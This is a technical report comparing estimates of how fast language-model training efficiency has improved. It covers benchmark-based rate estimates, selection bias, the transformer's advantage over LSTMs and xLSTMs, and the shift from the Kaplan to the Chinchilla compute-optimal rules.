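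Ho and colleagues were cautious about the figure. They found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, though they would not have expected to, since early researchers rarely trained models with very large amounts of compute. They also warned that the extrapolation does not account for how the gains depend on scale. Some older techniques may stop helping as models grow, and recent ones may do little or nothing for models much smaller than today's. They did not think their study provided compelling evidence that a developer could use all the modern innovations to make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one.

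Read literally, the 22,000-fold figure implies that a training run of 10^19 FLOP in 2023 could match a run of 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP using 2014 methods. Nobody has trained a 2014 model with that much compute, so the claim depends entirely on the assumption that the gain is the same at every scale. The estimation method also counts better training data as algorithmic progress, because it cannot separate the two.

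### Rates from test scores

The more recent estimates use scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. A single test is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, so researchers need to combine several. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 tests on one scale. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and higher on easier tests. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.6 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

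Their main estimate has two steps. First, they measured how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, using four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They then found that, after allowing for compute, the capability of leading models rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly fall in compute for the same capability is therefore

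e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it have large effects on the estimated rate. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives a rate of 4, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20. Across all three families, the intervals run from 1 to 50. Estimating the slope from every model with known compute gives a rate of only 2.7, but this approach wrongly attributes some algorithmic progress to compute.

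The differences between these slopes might also be evidence about whether gains depend on scale. If newer methods made the curve steeper, the newest family should have had the highest slope, but that family, Llama 3.1, had the lowest. The researchers could not explain this, and four models per family are too few to support much of a conclusion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured the length of task a model can complete, in human working time, and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. It found approximately equal slopes for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, as a scale-independent gain would produce. But both families are transformers from 2024, so the comparison cannot show whether the move from LSTMs to transformers made the curve steeper.

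The third method tracks how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability changes over time. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used it for *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher chose several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each level, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of that line is the fixed-capability rate.

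The median across levels was 16-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Weighting the levels by how reliable Scher judged them to be gave an average of 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used much the same method as a check and found a median of about 10-fold.

The method does not assume a particular shape for the scaling curve, so it could in principle detect scale dependence. This would show up as faster rates at higher levels. The table gives the yearly reduction factor at each level, from lowest to highest within each row. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the scale Scher used.

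| Capability | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scher |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5, 3 (levels 0.8 to 1.2) | 16, 70, 11, 9 (levels 5 to 20) |
| Middle | 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10 (levels 1.2 to 2.2) | 210, 17, 26, 17, 30,000 (levels 25 to 45) |
| High | 2, 2 (levels 2.0 to 2.4) | 2, 11, 6 (levels 50 to 60) |

In both columns, the fastest rates are in the middle and the slowest at the top. This is only weak evidence against scale dependence, because the estimates at both ends are unreliable. The rate at each of Scher's three highest levels comes from two record-setting models released within two months of each other. At the lowest levels, GPT-4 is the first model in the data, although weaker models, probably trained with less compute, had already reached some of those levels. This makes the starting compute too high and the later fall too steep.

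Single models can distort the middle levels as well. Scher's figure of 30,000 is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The difference does not mean that algorithms improved tenfold in a week. Similarly, GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, matched it with about a fifth of the compute, and a naive calculation would give a rate of 5^12, or 244 million-fold a year.

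Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that Scher's results depended largely on Grok 3 and one large Llama model. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection but kept others: developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests, test questions may leak into training data, and newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use less compute in training but more each time someone uses them.

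Scher's comparison of two Qwen models illustrates the last point. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model produces so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run. Even so, Shah agreed that threefold a year is too low for this kind of progress. Asked about one high level of capability, Shah expected the compute needed to fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher expected 20-fold.

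### When developers choose their own budgets

All the estimates from published models may be biased, because developers choose how much compute to use and their choices may depend on how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can make the measured rate too high or too low.

Suppose two developers train models in the same year. The first uses 10 units of compute and the second uses 160, but the first has algorithms four times as efficient. Measured by the second developer's algorithms, their effective compute is 40 and 160 units, a fourfold difference. A researcher who assumes that everyone has the same algorithms in a given year would attribute the second model's better performance to 16 times as much compute, when 4 times as much would produce the same improvement with the same algorithms.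 Since 16 is 4 squared, the researcher would estimate the scaling exponent at half its true value.

A year later, both developers' algorithms are three times as efficient and their budgets are unchanged. The researcher sees the loss fall and calculates how much extra compute would have had the same effect. Using an exponent half as large as it should be, the researcher gets 3 squared, or 9, so true progress of threefold a year looks like ninefold.

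The error reverses if the developer with the better algorithms also has the larger budget. The effective budgets are then 640 and 10, a 64-fold difference, and the researcher attributes all of it to a 16-fold difference in compute. The estimated exponent is therefore 1.5 times too high, and the researcher estimates 2.1-fold progress when the true figure is threefold.

Developers with better algorithms could tend to use either smaller or larger datasets. A company that only wants to release the best model can stop spending once its better algorithms have put it ahead. But the companies with the most data and compute may also employ the best engineers. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, and set true progress at 45% a year. The usual method estimated 93% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5%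 when it was +0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers' algorithms differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the actual bias is upward. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole difference and affected nothing else, the estimated growth rate of efficiency would be nine times too high. An estimate of threefold progress a year would fall to about 1.13-fold, and nine years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 instead of about 20,000.

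Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the full correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. They also generally left the irreducible loss out of their equation, which tends to lower fitted exponents, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. But leaving it out would also lower the yearly trend in loss, and the rate of progress depends on the ratio between that trend and the exponent. When Ho and colleagues put the irreducible loss back in, the doubling time hardly changed. A smaller bias could still change the estimate a lot, and the published data are not enough to determine in which direction.

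As a remedy, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers, rather than competing companies, decide how much compute each algorithm gets. Hernandez and Brown did this in their retraining, and Gundlach and colleagues did it in their experiments, but both used only small runs.

### The spread of current estimates

The table converts the main estimates to the factor by which the compute needed for the same performance falls each year. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because most are 95% confidence intervals, while those for the method of following the cheapest models run from the lowest to the highest result across capability levels.

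| Estimate | Performance measure | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Combined test scores | 6 | 1 to 50 |
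| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cheapest models | Combined test scores | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | Combined test scores, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) | 2 to 30,000 |

The lowest rate comes from the smallest training runs (10^16 to 10^17 FLOP), and the highest rates come from test scores of models that mostly used more than 10^23 FLOP. Innovations that help more at larger scales would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the estimates. The higher estimates are more recent and include some of the benefit of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Image classifiers and language models may also have improved at different speeds.

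Several rougher estimates fall near the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also cites a study of the prices companies charge for using their models, which puts efficiency gains at around threefold a year after allowing for competition and cheaper chips. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about the same training compute and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests gains of 2 to 5 times a year.

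Differences in the assumed annual rate compound into large differences within a few years. Bengio and colleagues write that, at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a sixfold annual gain, the top of their own range, would reduce the compute needed by about 1,300 times in four years. A reduction of 10 to 100 times over that period corresponds to a gain of only about twofold to threefold a year.

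Anson Ho, who worked on both *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. With updated data, the 95% interval for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had widened to between 1.5 and 64. Ho described Whitfill's objection as potentially devastating, but thought it unlikely that so many different approaches would all indicate rapid progress by coincidence. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

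Ho also found the number hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year efficiency would have improved about a million-fold. The two designs do not look different enough to account for that. Cunningham and colleagues report a far smaller saving, 700-fold, for matching GPT-2's loss, which is a much easier target. Ho suspects that much of the million-fold gain came from better data and scale-dependent innovations.

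## From recurrent networks to the transformer

If scale-dependent innovations explain much of the measured progress, the transformer is probably the most important of them. The transformers of 2017 clearly beat the LSTMs of their time, but it is less clear how that advantage changes with scale. Fits by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it grows with compute, which would mean that developers with small budgets have gained less from the transformer than those with large ones.

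### Why the transformer might have a steeper curve

The transformer's best-known advantage is parallel training. This saves time and money, because an LSTM must process tokens one after another, which leaves a modern chip idle for much of the training run. But an idle chip performs no FLOP, so parallel training alone cannot make loss fall faster with compute. The slow training of large LSTMs is probably part of the reason Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale.

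Recurrence also makes it harder to learn connections between distant words. Suppose a word depends on another word 500 tokens earlier. To teach an LSTM this connection, training has to pass a correction back through all 500 steps, and the correction tends to shrink along the way. The LSTM's gates reduce this problem but do not remove it. A transformer's attention connects the two positions directly.

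Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. As expected, LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later ones. The transformers' loss fell as a power law with position in the passage, and it fell more steeply in larger models, so larger transformers benefit more from a long context. If larger LSTMs do not benefit in the same way, the gap between the two designs should widen as models grow.

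Kaplan and colleagues also observed that a transformer learns short-range patterns first and long-range ones later in training. A very small training run may therefore end before the model benefits much from long context, and so show little of the transformer's advantage. This is only indirect evidence about scaling exponents, because they compared transformers with LSTMs by number of parameters, not by training compute.

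There is also a theoretical argument for equal slopes. If the text itself determines how quickly loss can fall, every competent architecture should have roughly the same exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses statistical properties of the text to predict the exponent for training data, giving 0.116 to 0.166 for Wikipedia articles and 0.172 to 0.198 for simple children's stories. The exponents measured in transformers were close to these ranges. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on text from a series of progressively simpler language models, and the exponents changed steadily along the series. These results show that the text affects the exponent, but both studies used transformers, so they don't show whether a network that makes poor use of long context would have the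 same exponent.

### Earlier comparisons of architectures

The best-known evidence for equal slopes predates the spread of the transformer. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same datasets. For language, they compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have a different internal structure, on 0.1% to 40% of a collection of about a billion words. As the data grew, loss fell at almost exactly the same rate for both, with exponents within 1% of 0.0656. Two speech recognition systems also shared an exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures lower the whole loss curve without making it steeper.

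That conclusion may not extend to the transformer, because every language model they tested was recurrent. Even the speech system that used attention was built largely from LSTM layers. They also measured how loss fell with data, and two models with the same data exponent can have different compute exponents. The best model size grew with the 0.69 power of the data for a two-layer LSTM and the 0.78 power for a four-layer LSTM. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, their shared data exponent of 0.0656 gives compute exponents of 0.0656 / 1.69 = 0.039 for the two-layer model and 0.0656 / 1.78 = 0.037 for the four-layer model. The difference is small, but it shows how an architecture can have a flatter compute curve just because its best size grows faster with data.

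In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) directly compared LSTMs and transformers at Amazon. They trained each network on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next tenth of a second of sound. The LSTMs were reasonably modern, with normalization and shortcut connections around their layers. Both designs approached the same irreducible loss, 0.306. Above that floor, the exponent for compute was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers, so halving the reducible loss took 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, and the two scaling curves cross, as they should if the transformer's advantage depends on scale. But speech prediction differs from language modeling in both the task and the measure of error, so only the ratio of the exponents, about 1.2, is a useful guide to language models.

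*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google, 2022) compared the transformer with ten other designs, none of them an LSTM. The researchers trained models of roughly 15 million to 40 billion parameters on web text, all for 524,288 steps, and measured how steeply performance improved with the compute needed to run the model. The slope was highest for the ordinary transformer, at 0.54, and between 0.43 and 0.50 for five close variants. It was only 0.32 for lightweight convolutions, which combine each token with a limited window of its neighbours, and 0.25 for the Performer, which approximates attention using less compute.

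The convolutional models are especially relevant to small budgets because the smallest had a loss of 2.50, almost the same as the smallest transformer's 2.47. At the largest size, the convolutional model's loss was 1.75 and the transformer's was 1.49. The wider gap fits the idea that access to distant tokens matters more as models grow. However, Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so their slopes show the effect of increasing model size, not of compute-optimal training.

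*Rethinking LLM Advancement* found a similar pattern among changes to the transformer itself. In tests on a small model, the advances it classed as compute-dependent, all of which altered the attention mechanism, either did nothing or slightly worsened performance. The paper does not explain why they depended on compute, but the finding suggests that small experiments can easily miss the benefits of better attention mechanisms.

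### LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues studied the question directly for language models. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on C4, a large collection of web text, using the same tokenizer and 128-token passages. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million.

To represent good practice from before the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM, with settings mainly from a careful 2017 study. They departed from that study by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing its data. With so much web text, memorization was not a concern, and removing dropout cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every scale and had a flatter curve.

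They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each design. At each of 11 widths, they ran short trials with eight learning rates and estimated the best one. They then fitted a formula relating the best learning rate to model size and used it to set the rate for the full runs. Each full run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual rule of thumb, so that no model would stop before its most efficient point.

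The comparison of the designs uses only the points at which no other model in the same family had reached a lower loss with the same compute. It subtracts an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fits a power law to the points above 10^16 FLOP.

| Model family | Scaling exponent | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

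Most of the change in slope is between the first two rows. The curve for the transformer with 2017-style components is already nearly as steep as the curve for the modern one, so in these experiments the steeper slope came mostly from the original design rather than later refinements.

The 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains given earlier for reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5 come from these fits. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold for 2017 budgets, which were roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP on the trend they use. That is about 30 times the compute of their largest LSTM run.

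They note that the 77-fold gain is only slightly above earlier estimates. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which model's budget the estimates refer to. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer give a gain of about 40-fold if 10^19 FLOP is the LSTM's budget and about 130-fold if it is the transformer's.

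### How much the fitted slopes can support

The LSTM fit covers only about one order of magnitude, from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP. Over that range, reducible loss on the fitted line falls from 3.36 to 2.88. With the modern transformer's exponent, it would have fallen to 2.71. The difference of 0.17 is well above the variation of 0.02 to 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs of the same model, so the LSTM's flatter line is unlikely to be just noise.

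The size of the gap between the exponents is much harder to establish. As noted earlier, changing this gap by 25%, with the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, can lower the estimated total gain in 2023 to 485 or raise it to 35,860. Yet at 10^17 FLOP, the top of the measured range, the lines with the changed gap differ from the original by only about 0.04 in loss. That is no more than the variation between single runs, so very similar results could support totals that differ by a factor of about 70.

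Using many runs reduces this uncertainty, and the reported 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001. That interval is probably too narrow, because many of the fitted points come from successive stages of the same training runs. It also doesn't account for tuning errors, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to matter more.

When they instead changed the exponent and held the coefficient A fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This range overstates the uncertainty because holding A fixed turns the line around its value at 1 FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the data, which changes the losses predicted for the experiments themselves. At the low end of the range, an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP would have a reducible loss of 2.2, whereas the line fitted to the actual runs gives 2.9. The range of 485 to 35,860 is therefore the better guide, but it assumes that the lines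 stay straight. Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that the difference in slope might change with scale, in which case even a perfect fit to small runs would give the wrong answer at 10^22 FLOP.

The estimated gain at 10^23 FLOP has already fallen once. The newsletter extended the lines then available to that budget and got a gain of more than 20,000, while the current lines give about 7,900.

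#### Tuning and size of the LSTMs

Poor tuning could produce a false difference in slope if it affected large LSTMs more than small ones. To account for the whole difference, it would have to raise the loss of the largest LSTMs by 0.17, or about 4%, without affecting the smallest. That is possible, since removing dropout changed the loss by more than three times as much. The learning-rate trials also stopped at a width of 256, so the four largest LSTMs, which have widths of 288 to 384 and affect the slope most, used learning rates extrapolated from smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and note that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well.

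The small size of the models could also explain part of the difference in slope. At a width of 384, the vocabulary table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has 16 layers, which hold more than half of its parameters. As the transformers grew, a rising share of their compute went into the layers that process context, while most of the LSTMs' compute continued to go into the vocabulary. This effect would fade in much larger models, where the vocabulary table is a small share of the parameters in either design.

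Gundlach and colleagues found that adding a second layer made their LSTMs worse, but Droppo and Elibol found that the best depth grew with width, at one layer for every 256 units. By that rule, a single layer is about right for most of the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained, but an LSTM with a width of 2,048 should have eight. Extending the single-layer curve to 10^22 FLOP therefore describes a model that a competent engineer would probably not build. Hernandez and Brown measured a much smaller saving against the more refined of two LSTM translation systems, which also suggests that engineering matters.

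#### The length of the passages

A passage of 128 tokens is only about 100 English words. Kaplan and colleagues found the transformer's advantage in the later tokens of passages eight times as long, so the experiment may understate that advantage, particularly for larger models. Scaling experiments on short passages can still be useful. Barkeshli and colleagues used two-layer transformers with a context of only 100 tokens and reproduced several of the main findings about language-model scaling.

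Another setting, which Gundlach and colleagues took from the 2017 study, worked against the LSTM by limiting how far corrections were passed back during training to 32 tokens. The LSTM could carry information further but got no direct training signal for doing so, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens. If larger models gain more from long-range patterns, this limit would hold back the large LSTMs most and flatten their curve. The short passages and the 32-token limit bias the result in opposite directions, and the published experiments do not show which effect is larger.

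### Newer recurrent networks at larger scale

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, between transformers and the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. The xLSTM keeps a fixed-size memory but stores it as a grid of numbers instead of a single list, and it can process the tokens of a passage in parallel during training. The transformers were built like Meta's Llama 2, and both kinds of model used the same web text and passages of 8,192 tokens.

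The study included 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets of 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest run used more than ten times as much compute as the largest run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment. Together, the runs used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $800,000 at the price used earlier in this report. It would be hard to justify spending that much on a comparable study of traditional LSTMs.

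The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every budget, and their loss curves were almost parallel. The exponents were 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer at 22 tokens per parameter, and even closer at higher ratios. The last column of the table below shows how much the transformer's gain over the recurrent network grows when the transformer's budget increases tenfold, calculated from the exponents.

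| Comparison | Recurrent exponent | Transformer exponent | Growth in gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droppo and Elibol, speech | 0.167 | 0.197 | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, LSTM | 0.067 | 0.093 | 2.4-fold |
| Beck and colleagues, xLSTM | 0.046 to 0.047 | 0.047 to 0.050 | 1.05-fold to 1.16-fold |

A gain that grows 2.4-fold per order of magnitude increases about 80-fold over five orders of magnitude, while one that grows 1.05-fold to 1.16-fold increases only 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold. Compared with the xLSTM, the transformer also starts out less efficient, with a gain below 1.

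The exponents in the last row are lower partly because Beck and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss. Subtracting the same irreducible loss from both curves would raise the xLSTM's exponent proportionately more, because its losses are closer to that value. The small remaining difference might then disappear or reverse.

Some caution about the comparison is reasonable because three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM, and both designs used a training recipe adapted from an earlier xLSTM model. This may have helped the xLSTM's absolute performance, but it is less likely to have made the two slopes match across more than four orders of magnitude. Beck and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that other designs whose computation grows only in proportion to text length scaled about as well as transformers.

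These results make it unlikely that recurrence itself causes a flatter curve. The xLSTM's advantage in compute also increased as Beck and colleagues lengthened the passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of passage length. However, they measured only average loss and did not test retrieval of details from far back in a text, a task on which a fixed-size memory might do worse.

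How a recurrent network is trained may matter as much as its structure. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) trains a recurrent network to imitate a teacher network. In tests on simple children's stories, the recurrent network improved smoothly with size, and the gap between it and its teacher shrank. If recurrent networks had an inherent limit, the gap should have grown. The two networks' curves had different shapes, so a single exponent would not describe the comparison well.

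None of this shows that the LSTMs of 2012 to 2017 would have scaled well. Gundlach and colleagues left out the xLSTM and other later variants to measure progress from the methods of that period. For that purpose, their evidence and the speech experiments suggest a steeper curve for the transformer, although the gain at 10^22 FLOP could plausibly be several times smaller or larger than they estimate. The xLSTM matters more for developers' choices now. It beat the transformer even at the bottom of the tested range, where a run costs about $7. Because the curves are nearly parallel, the proportional saving there is at least as large as at 10^22 FLOP.

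## Compute-optimal training

A developer who has chosen the transformer still has to decide how large a model to train. Published advice on model size changed in 2022, but for budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, the old and new advice lead to nearly the same loss.

### The rules of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model size that reached each level of loss with the least compute. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows with compute (C) as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They reasoned that large models learn more from each token, so training a small model until it stops improving wastes compute.

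They also noticed that the rule could not hold forever, because it increases the amount of text so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below what any model could reach with that much text. They estimated this would happen at roughly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their scaling laws to break down by then.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute. Second, they compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Third, they fitted a formula for loss to all the results. The exponents relating model size to compute were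 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should each grow about threefold when compute grows tenfold.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared two models trained with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size the paper's own analysis recommended, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan's analysis recommended. The smaller model reached a lower loss. The paper then introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

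### Why the first rule was wrong

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its flaws one at a time, using compute budgets from about 10^16 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed on one collection of web text.

| Cumulative change to the experiment | Exponent for model size |
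|---|---|
| Settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The output layer turns a transformer's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% in the experiment's larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Small models therefore look much smaller than they are, and the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

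Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than some of the small runs needed in total. Those runs did best when they continued past the warmup, so they seemed to need a lot of data. Larger runs did not have this problem, so the amount of data needed appeared to grow slowly as runs got larger.

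The batches were also too large for small models. With half a million tokens in each training step, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this and adjusted for it, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, that the learning-rate decay didn't match the length of each run, but this mismatch had little effect.

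Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed how much the exponent depends on which parameters are counted. They trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary table. They give less weight to the training settings than Porian and colleagues do, partly because they set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 instead of the original 0.88.

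All these errors shrink as models grow, so they were largest in the small runs from which Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues avoided two of the three in their small runs by counting all the compute and scaling the warmup to each run.

Fixing the training settings helped small runs in a way that the choice of model size did not. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning each cut the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets, but made little difference at larger ones. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for modern transformers, lowering the loss by 0.5 to the level expected at 10^16 FLOP would take nearly six times as much compute. This conversion between two experiments is rough, but it suggests that some improvements favour small budgets. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, became more useful as compute grew.

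### Deriving the gain from switching

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain without training any models. They take the loss formula from the third method of Hoffmann and colleagues as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Under the 6ND rule, the loss is lowest when N is about 0.60 × C^0.45. With that split, the compute needed to reach a loss L is

C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

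A developer following the 2020 rule would instead choose N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27. Putting those values into the loss formula gives the loss this developer would get. The gain is the developer's budget divided by the compute that the best split would need for the same loss:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

At 10^22 FLOP, for example, the two terms in brackets are 0.100 and 0.442, giving a reducible loss of 0.541. The best split reaches that loss with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 3.4.

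| Budget (FLOP) | 2020 rule: parameters and tokens | Best split: parameters and tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million, 970 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 50 million, 3.4 billion | 81 million, 2.1 billion | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 640 million, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5.2 billion, 320 billion | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4.0 trillion | 18 |

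These gains are calculated from the budget of a developer using the old rule. If the developer using the new rule had the 10^22 FLOP budget instead, the gain would be about 6.

#### Why the gain shrinks and then grows

The two rules recommend the same model at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where the gain is exactly 1. The 2020 rule recommends models that are too small and trained on too much text below that budget, and models that are too large and trained on too little above it. The gain rises in both directions, but slowly at first, because loss is not very sensitive to model size near the optimum. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute. In the table, their rule gives 0.62 times the best size at 10^18 FLOP and 2.2 times at 10^20, almost exactly the ends of that range.

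The gain from a better split depends on scale in a different way from the transformer's gain. Replacing the LSTM changed the slope of a nearly straight line. Here both developers train the same network and follow the same loss formula, but one splits compute poorly between model size and data. The old rule's reducible loss is the sum of two power laws, so its curve bends. At 10^16 FLOP, it falls with a local exponent of 0.20, faster than the best split's 0.15, because the old rule's split is getting closer to the best one. By 10^24 FLOP, the exponent is 0.09. The gain can't fall below 1, as the transformer's can in a very small run, because no split can beat the best one.

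### How reliable the numbers are

Hoffmann and colleagues note that the loss formula fits runs below 10^21 FLOP less well, because their fitting method effectively treated many of those runs as outliers. The formula also conflicts somewhat with their other two methods. The best split in the table has 40 tokens per parameter at 10^20 FLOP and 98 at 10^24, whereas the usual rule is 20 at any budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, partly reconstructed the original data and refitted the formula. With the new constants, which Pearce and Song reproduce, the exponent for model size is 0.51 and the conflict largely disappears.

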